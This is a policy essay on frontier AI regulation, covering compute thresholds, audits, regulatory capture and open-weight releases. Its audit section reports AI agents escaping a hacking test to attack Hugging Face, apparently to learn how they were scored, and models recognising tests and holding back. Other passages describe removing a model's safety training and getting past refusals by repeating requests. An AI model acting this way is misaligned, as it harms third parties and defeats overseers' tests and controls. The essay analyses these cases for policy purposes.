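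These statements suggest that Anthropic still supports the money test, but they don't establish whether the draft's definitions include it. The law firm Baker Botts attributes the test to the framework and describes the draft only as covering the most powerful frontier models. If the draft uses only the 10²⁵ threshold, Sacks's objection to it is largely correct. The firm also notes that the draft borrows language from California, so the draft may instead impose some duties, but not all, on small developers above the threshold.

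Whether thresholds spare small developers matters more as the proposed duties grow, because a start-up can survive writing a report more easily than a blocked release. In the essay that preceded Sacks's November remarks, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments before training and for audits that could block unsafe systems, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

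Distance from the frontier is a poor reason to raise the threshold. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could help an amateur make a pathogen, it would be just as dangerous after someone else trained a model 100 times larger. A better reason would be evidence that models of this size do little harm. There is some evidence of this, since such models have been in public use since 2023 without causing a known catastrophe. But it comes mostly from older models, and developers using today's methods get more capability from the same compute.

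### Harmless models caught, dangerous models missed

A training-compute threshold can wrongly cover models that pose no serious danger. A company might use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre chatbot or a model that only translates. If the duties start with a cheap assessment, wrongly covering such a model costs about as much as the assessment.

Missing a dangerous model could be far more harmful, and developers have several ways to build a capable model without much training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities for a fraction of the compute. A developer can also have a model reason at length or try many solutions before it answers, which uses compute that doesn't count as training. Better methods also reduce the training compute needed. In the company's own tests, DeepSeek's 2024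 model matched leading closed models on many benchmarks. It was trained with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU presumption.

A narrow model can be dangerous with much less training compute than a general one. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, one-thousandth of its general threshold.

A threshold's effect also depends on which compute regulators count. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, include compute used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, on the grounds that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and at most about 14%. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more compute into later stages of training, particularly reinforcement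 learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Leaving those stages out now would make the threshold easier to avoid. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler noted that changes made after the main run could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could thus perform like one trained with 10²⁵ while staying well under the EU threshold.

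The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon be obsolete. At the time, she led a research laboratory at Cohere, an AI company that was smaller than the frontier developers and had an interest in the outcome. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for, because a first filter can be crude if better tests follow. Their reply holds for harmless models above the threshold, which later tests can clear. It is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which no later test examines. Heim and Koessler point to other laws that cover some of these cases, such as rules for particular uses of AI. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, though the Commission first has to find out that the model is dangerous.

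Lawmakers can close some of the gaps directly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. This threshold covers serious commercial efforts but spares student projects. But to apply the rule, the regulator must know where the training data came from, and a developer that has copied a rival's model without permission is unlikely to disclose this.

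### How a fixed threshold drifts

A threshold written into law as a number of operations changes its meaning every year. Suppose compute gets 30% cheaper each year. A run of 10²⁵ operations that cost $7 million in 2024 then costs

$7 million × 0.7⁵ ≈ $1.2 million

in 2029. Duties that cost $1 million would add about 14% to the cost of the run in 2024 but would almost double it in 2029. A threshold that only well-funded companies could reach would by then cover any start-up with a modest investment.

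Suppose also that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year.

| Year | Cost of 10²⁵ operations | Operations needed to match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁵ | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 million | 10²⁵ | $7 million |
| 2026 | $3.4 million | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $860,000 |
| 2029 | $1.2 million | 3.1 × 10²³ | $37,000 |

By 2029, the legislature would have to raise the threshold to about 6 × 10²⁵ to keep covering only developers who can spend $7 million on a run. But it would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10²³ to keep covering every model as capable as the 2024 one. No single threshold can do both, since the two figures differ by a factor of about 190.

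Heim and Koessler describe the same conflict without these numbers. Better methods are a reason to lower a threshold. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the covered models are safe and the growing number of poorly funded developers it would reach. They add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and on how well society can withstand an attack. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for example, can tolerate more capable models than one that doesn't.

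A separate test based on revenue and spending resolves part of the conflict. If that test determines who can afford the duties, regulators can set the compute threshold according to danger, and even lower it, without burdening start-ups. But if the duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, a small developer is exempt however dangerous its model is. This gap widens as training gets cheaper, and by 2029 training the model in the last row of the table would cost less than a new car.

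Exempting small developers is efficient only if it saves more in compliance costs than it adds in expected harm. Suppose an exemption frees 200 small developers from duties that cost each of them $1 million a year, saving $200 million a year. If those duties would have lowered the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point, the exemption gives up $500 million in expected benefit to save $200 million. A brief safety test at $50,000 per developer would cost $10 million in total and would be worth that cost if it achieved at least 2% of the same risk reduction.

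### Measuring capability instead

A law could set a capability threshold, which would cover any model that can do dangerous things, however much compute it took to train. This is closer to what legislators care about, and it treats a $37,000 model and a $700 million one alike if both can help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's framework suggests that lawmakers may eventually need such a threshold, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. To cover small developers, the capability threshold would have to replace the money test as well as the compute threshold.

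But under a capability threshold, a developer has to test a model to learn whether the law requires testing. If everyone must run the full set of tests, small developers face the cost that a threshold should spare them. The results also come only after training, when someone could already steal the model. Heim and Koessler conclude that capability tests are, at least for now, too difficult and too late to serve as a first filter. They would use the tests as a second step, for models above a compute threshold.

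Cheap screening would weaken the objection about cost. A regulator could publish a short automated test and require the full evaluation only of models that score above a set level. Most small developers would then pay only a few thousand dollars. But a developer who wants to avoid the full evaluation has a reason to make its model do badly on the short test, so the regulator would have to repeat some of the tests itself.

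"Effective compute" is a compromise that multiplies the number of operations by how much more efficient the training method is than that of a base year. If methods are eight times as efficient as in the base year, 3 × 10²⁴ operations count as 2.4 × 10²⁵. This would correct for part of the drift, but there is no agreed way to measure the multiplier, and developers keep their best methods secret. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. They would also consider adding the number of users, to cover widely used models whose failures could affect many people at once, but that number is also unavailable before release.

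### Regulating the company

A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would base frontier rules more on the company than on the model. A company's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute might trigger the rules, which would often govern its procedures, such as how it secures its systems or decides what to release.

A threshold on a company's total spending suits the way developers now work. A frontier company may train dozens of models, distil some from others and use the strongest only internally. A threshold on each training run leads to disputes over which run counts, whereas total spending covers all of them. Accountants also already measure spending, and a start-up with $20 million would clearly be exempt under a $1 billion threshold, without having to count operations.

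A spending threshold would also misclassify some companies. It would cover a company that spends $1 billion on self-driving cars and trains no general-purpose model, unless the law applied only to companies that also train a model above some size. It would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model for $1 million. Companies could also split up to avoid the threshold, with one firm training the model and another selling it. California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, which addresses the simplest version of this but may not catch a nominally independent start-up that depends on one large investor for its money and chips.

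Combining a company-size threshold with a compute or capability threshold could cover most cases. Company size is a good trigger for expensive duties, such as audits and strong security, because those duties then fall mainly on firms that can pay for them. Other developers could have to run a cheap test if their models exceed a low compute or capability threshold. This would place a small burden on academics and hobbyists, but it would miss fewer dangerous models than exempting them completely.

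### Who moves the threshold

Because of the drift, the power to change a threshold matters about as much as its starting level. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

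Anthropic's June framework would have a federal agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. The October draft appears to give the agency much less discretion. Hashim writes that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Since the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, stronger rules would have to come from Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls rulemaking power "almost nonexistent" in the draft and "very strong" in the competing FRONTIER Act (quoted in thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

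Bullock also notes, as a reason for limiting the agency, that a president who disliked a particular AI company could use broad powers against it. Small developers have a similar worry, since an agency that can lower a threshold can subject them to rules the legislature never meant for them. But if only Congress can change the threshold, a change may take years, and at the rates in the table the compute needed for a given capability falls by three quarters every two years.

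A formula could move the threshold automatically. If a law set it at 5% of the largest known training run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ today and, with fourfold growth each year, about 3 × 10²⁷ in 2029. This would address Sacks's complaint about the distance from the frontier and require no discretion. But it would also release models from oversight merely because others had grown larger, so it would suit a legislature that wants to oversee only frontier models, but not one that wants to cover every dangerous model.

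Dividing the power between the legislature and an agency is more promising. The legislature could set the money test, since who should bear the cost is a political choice, and an agency with technical staff could set the compute figure. To limit abuse, the law could bar the agency from moving the figure by more than a factor of ten without a new vote, and require it to publish its evidence for each change. With the money test fixed in law, a lower compute figure would cover more models from large companies while leaving start-ups exempt from the heavier duties.

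## Do mandatory evaluations and audits favour the largest companies?

Most American proposals impose expensive duties, including evaluations and independent audits, only on large developers. Unlike publishing a report, these depend on people outside the company. If few people are qualified, a developer may have to wait for them as well as pay them, and a company with little cash can't wait long.

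### What a mandate requires

Evaluation starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators give the model tasks that would be useful to a criminal, such as breaking into a computer network or correcting a mistake in a laboratory procedure. They often switch off the model's safeguards to see what it could do if someone got past them, and test the safeguards separately.

The developer compares the results with its safety framework, the document that sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it will respond to them. An outside body may then audit the developer's compliance with the framework, and may also assess whether the framework itself is adequate. A developer can pass a compliance audit by promising very little, so a law that requires only such an audit rewards weak frameworks.

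Outside evaluators and auditors both need access to confidential material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. It grades audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and level 2 relies less on what the company says about itself. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

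Finally, someone decides whether to release the model. Under California's SB 53, the developer makes that decision and publishes a report, whereas under an approval system every release has to wait for permission from a regulator or an assessor.

### What tests catch and miss

Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that breaks into a network clearly has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed outside the test. The evaluators may have given it poor instructions, the model may have recognised the test and held back, or a user may later give it better tools. Tests also miss rare behaviour. If an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) attacks an outsider in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

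In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of how well they could hack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test scored them. The test caused harm, but it also revealed that agents would cooperate to attack a real company. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

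A law that requires more testing should therefore also require developers to contain the tests. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of that bill, wanted to add such a requirement. But secure test environments cost money, and much of that cost is the same for small developers and testing firms as for large ones.

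Congress could also exclude such incidents by accident. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a powerful system to be shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, so it would not cover a repeat of the breach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) probably would, because it would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of learning of it, with no exception for tests.

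### The state bills

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its SB 315 introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Until then, there will be no evidence on their costs or findings.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused. Certification would have been voluntary, but a start-up that couldn't afford it would have faced lawsuits without the protection its larger rivals had.

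AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. This would have helped a small developer find a reputable auditor but would not have made the audit cheaper. Neither bill appears to be law as of December 2026, and neither is in Tam's survey of state frontier laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

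| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual compliance audit |
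| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

The verifier would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

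The bill doesn't appear to make developers wait for a verifier's permission before releasing a model, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes no such requirement. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable period of 90 days on a full one.

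The sponsors narrowed the verification requirement before introducing the bill. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, required every large frontier developer to hire licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft set the threshold at $500 million in revenue. A company with $1 billion in revenue would have needed a verifier under the draft but would need only an annual compliance audit under the July bill.

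H.R. 9925 has been with House committees since 23 July and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. She had released an outline but no full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December that none of a panel's three speakers expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

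### Approval, embedded evaluators and government review

Anthropic called in June for a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government would block or reverse the release of models that fail safety standards. Under its milder October draft, only a judge could halt a model. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles for a law.

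Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. They can watch a model during training and internal use, so the developer doesn't have to finish the model and then wait for them to start work. Anthropic says it has begun working with some voluntarily. But each developer needs its own team all year round, which only large companies can easily support. Evaluators may also grow reluctant to criticise developers they share an office with.

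The government could also review models itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to the newsletter Amuse on X. Government reviewers would not depend on developers for fees. They could still have a backlog, and an administration could favour companies it likes.

### Prices and people

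Nobody appears to have published the price of a full frontier audit. The Future Society assumed that outside testers cost $3,000 a day each. At that rate, ten testers working for 60 days would cost $1.8 million. That is about 0.5% of yearly AI spending for a developer just inside the FRONTIER Act's large tier, and 3% for a start-up that spends $60 million a year.

There is no official count of qualified assessors either. A few organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, have tested frontier models before release. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of auditors without a loss of quality. Many of these researchers work for organisations that could sell or promote audits, so they have an interest in that growth. A shortage is still plausible, because assessors need expertise in AI and security, and often in biology, and AI companies compete for the same people.

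The FRONTIER Act partly allows for the shortage. The duty to hire a verifier begins no earlier than one year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. But a single verifier with room for one client would start that one-year period for every very large developer.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often to keep out new rivals. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938. The board controlled who could compete, whereas the aviation agency that Anthropic wants to copy regulates safety. But a safety agency can also keep out newcomers if it takes too long to approve them.

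Companies can win rules that favour them because a few companies that each gain a lot organise more easily than many customers who each lose a little. Suppose an approval rule raises profits by $100 million at each of three companies and costs 100 million customers $5 each. The customers lose $500 million in total and the companies gain $300 million, but hardly any customer will lobby Congress over $5.

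In a September post reproduced by Townhall (2026), David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking a "regulatory approval process" and of wanting evaluators to police competitors who are not at the frontier. He also called the evaluator METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He argued that the two companies can slow down without anyone's permission if their models are dangerous.

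The post gives no evidence about METR. METR has said that AI companies don't pay it for evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This partly answers the accusation about money, but not the ones about friendships or a shared outlook. In a field this small, people move between developers and evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for those who do.

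The content of a rule is better evidence of capture than large companies' support for it, because a company that truly fears a disaster and a company that wants to exclude its rivals might both ask for mandatory audits. Judging by the FRONTIER Act's content, the charge of capture against it is fairly weak. Obernolte says that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, and the bill's tiers support his claim. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to pay for licensed verifiers, while their smaller rivals would not. The Commerce Department could raise the size thresholds but not lower them.

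The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry. Amuse on X argues that such a report would come too late, after a few verifiers had taken over the market. The newsletter proposes that verifiers publish their waiting times and give written reasons when they reject a developer, and that developers be allowed to take valid evidence from one verifier to another. These changes would cost little and would make it harder for a verifier to exploit its position.

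The bill could still allow regulatory capture because it requires safety frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices, which in a young industry are mostly those of the leading companies. A developer with an equally safe but unfamiliar method might have to spend more to satisfy its auditor.

### What a queue would cost

How long developers wait depends on how busy the assessors are. If requests arrive at random and one team handles them in turn, a standard formula gives

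average wait = average length of an assessment × u / (1 − u)

where *u* is the share of the time that the team is busy. The formula assumes that some assessments take much longer than others. With an average of 30 days per assessment, the waits are as follows.

| Share of time the team is busy | Average wait before an assessment starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days |
| 67% | 60 days |
| 80% | 120 days |
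| 90% | 270 days |

A small rise in demand for assessments can cause a large rise in delay, so a government that wants short queues has to pay for assessors who are idle part of the time.

Suppose a start-up has $60 million in the bank, spends $5 million a month, and can't release its model without an assessment. It would spend about $10 million, a sixth of its cash, during a 60-day queue. The wait makes nobody safer, since the assessment hasn't started. The loss is less than $10 million if the staff can do other useful work in the meantime, and more if the release would have brought in customers or investors.

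A company that spends $500 million a month would lose $1 billion by the same calculation. It can probably survive the delay, because its older products keep earning money. It can also pay assessors a retainer to reserve their time, which lengthens the queue for everyone else.

The FRONTIER Act would not put this start-up in a queue, because the start-up spends $180 million over three years, far below the $1 billion at which audits begin. Anthropic's June framework would also exempt it. The example is an argument against a law that requires approval for every model above a compute threshold, whatever the size of its developer.

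Companies exempt from mandatory audits could still have to queue for one if their customers require it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI. A start-up that wants to sell to a public hospital might then need an audit even though no safety law requires one.

If a legislature does want an approval system, it could set a deadline after which a developer may release its model unless the assessor objects. This would limit delays, but some models would be released unexamined when assessors were overloaded. The legislature could reduce this risk by allowing automatic release only for models that had passed a short initial test.

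### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient. According to Keith, Utah legislators are considering how to prevent this.

Limiting the duty to a few large developers spares small companies, but it makes verifiers more dependent on each client. A verifier with six clients paying equal fees could lose a sixth of its revenue by offending one of them, compared with 0.5% if it had 200. But having many clients doesn't guarantee honesty. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had thousands and still approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron.

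There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in this group reduced their pollution.

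An AI regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on developers. If the levy rose with revenue, the audit would no longer be a fixed cost that weighs most on small companies. The main difficulty is that random assignment works poorly when only two or three organisations can carry out the audits.

### The precedent in financial audits

The United States has tried mandatory audits for companies of very different sizes. After the frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls against accounting errors and fraud, and an outside auditor to check that assessment.

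Complying with Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires public companies to report on their internal financial controls, cost far more than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had forecast. The SEC estimated an average of $91,000 a year per company, not counting the auditor's fees. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, a business association, companies reported an average of $4.36 million for the first year. This figure included auditors' fees and came mostly from large companies, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

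The burden was also much heavier for small companies. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), the GAO compared the total audit fees of companies that had implemented section 404. Those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, almost nine times the median of $0.13 for those worth over $1 billion.

The SEC repeatedly postponed the outside audit of controls for most companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. Their managers must still assess the controls themselves. Some companies seem to have stayed small to avoid the audit. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies with a reason to stay under the limit invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders.

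The exemption had another cost, because some companies left weak controls uncorrected. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that those that failed to find and fix weak controls lost $719 million in earnings. The second figure is less certain, since it depends on what the companies would have earned with better controls.

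The precedent supports the fear that compulsory audits burden small companies most, and gives good reason to distrust early cost forecasts. It also supports starting with the largest companies, as the FRONTIER Act does. But exempting small companies could do much more harm in AI, because a dangerous model from a small developer could hurt millions of people, while bad accounts at a small company mainly hurt its own investors and lenders. The FRONTIER Act's revenue test, like California's, also exempts laboratories that have no product yet, so even one that had spent $5 billion on AI would face no compulsory audit.

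## Can dangerous capabilities be restricted without giving up open models?

A safety test protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would work only while a model runs on its developer's servers, because an order to the developer would not stop other people from running their own copies of an open-weight model.

Lawmakers can correct most mistakes in a rule, for example by raising a threshold that burdens start-ups, but they can't undo an open model's release. This makes open release the issue on which safety is hardest to reconcile with the other values.

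### What a developer gives up on release

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. As Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it can do none of this with downloaded copies. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train that refusal away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 2026 model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the refusals just by repeating the request.

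A safety evaluation therefore covers only the version that the developer tested, which is another reason to test a model with its safeguards off.

A law that relies on withdrawing models has to exempt open-weight models or, in effect, ban them. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts them by covering only models that companies host. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 caused the same dispute in 2024, and strict liability can also deter open release. Mowshowitz is right about rules that apply to the model itself. Other rules, such as requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders, can reduce some of the same risks without restricting publication.

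### How long a restriction would hold

Open models trail the best closed ones, so closed developers' safeguards protect the public until an open model catches up. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures hacking separately. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few simulated attacks.

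| Estimate | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the true gaps are almost twice as wide as public benchmarks show, which would turn four months into seven or eight. It compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for.

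If criminals with an unguarded model would do $300 million of damage a month, holding the capability back for five months avoids $1.5 billion of damage each time the frontier reaches a new level. Delay alone does much less against a catastrophe that is equally likely in every year, because five months is only about 4% of the exposure over ten years. Any further benefit depends on how defenders use the time.

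A ban on open release could lengthen the window, but only if it applied to the leading developers. The strongest open models in 2026 are Chinese, so an American ban would stop American developers but leave GLM-5.3 online. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

China has since begun to impose its own limits. In October its commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba then launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. If other Chinese developers follow, the lag will grow, and an American restriction would achieve more than it could have in the summer.

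### What openness is worth

Lower prices are the easiest benefit of open models to measure in money. Any company may host an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many models and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models there cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet accounted for 80% of usage.

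Nagle and Yue combined data on prices, usage and benchmark scores to find cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better. They estimate that switching would have saved these customers $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter alone in 2025. When they scale this up to a market of $35.1 billion, their preferred estimate is $24.8 billion a year. Estimates range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other assumptions about the size of the market and which open model replaces the closed one.

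This is money that customers could have saved but didn't. Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching. It also excludes any advantage of closed models that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software and has an interest in the result.

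In the reverse calculation, Nagle and Yue estimated that existing users of open models would lose between $350 million and $1.23 billion by moving to closed ones. This is closer to what a sudden ban would have cost in 2025. The figure has probably grown. The investor Tunguz reports that open models handled 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter in a 2026 snapshot, though its customers are unusually willing to switch. None of these sums includes the value of adapting open models to new uses.

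The cost of a restriction depends heavily on its scope. If a tenth of the $24.8 billion came from tasks that only the newest open models could do, a rule that always held back the newest models would cost about $2.5 billion a year, while a rule against all open release would cost the full $24.8 billion.

Other benefits of open models are harder to value in money. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building and the supplier can't change or discontinue the model. Researchers can study open models' internal workings, as AISI does in some of its safety research.

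Openness also helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. Requests from a defender can look much like requests from an attacker. Low prices also help both defenders and attackers. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with a closed Anthropic model and would cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

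### Does the marginal-risk test still favour openness?

Supporters of open models argue that a criminal could do much of the same harm without them. They would judge a release by its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm without it

Without a given open model, a criminal still has textbooks, the web, closed models and older open ones. The risk the model adds beyond these is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst names a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence of what open models add, then considers how easily defences could adapt and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk.

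In 2024 the available evidence mostly favoured openness. In an experiment by the research institute RAND, teams that used a language model to plan a biological attack did no better than teams with only the internet. A US government agency, the NTIA, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but said the government should be ready to act as capabilities grew.

Models have since become far better at hacking. In July 2026, American and British government evaluators tested an open Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, which measures the ability to attack hardened software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.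 In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

When a browser maker publishes the code for a security fix, attackers can study it before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The same month, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That shows misuse but not marginal risk, because the hackers might have managed with other tools.

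The risk an open model adds should be measured against the help that criminals can already get. GLM-5.3 would add little if everyone could already use Mythos 5 to attack software, but Anthropic can refuse criminals and ban them. A model six months behind the frontier can therefore still add a good deal to that help. The test still favours publishing models that are no more dangerous than open ones already in circulation, which probably covers most releases, but it no longer clearly favours publishing the first open model with a new offensive skill.

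DeepSeek now uses a similar test. In December it published a policy that rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, according to Inc. Russia. If a model is weaker than the best open models, DeepSeek may release it after standard checks. If the model matches the best open models but trails the best closed ones, an internal ethics committee must approve the release. If the model matches the best closed models in any of these areas, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before releasing it.

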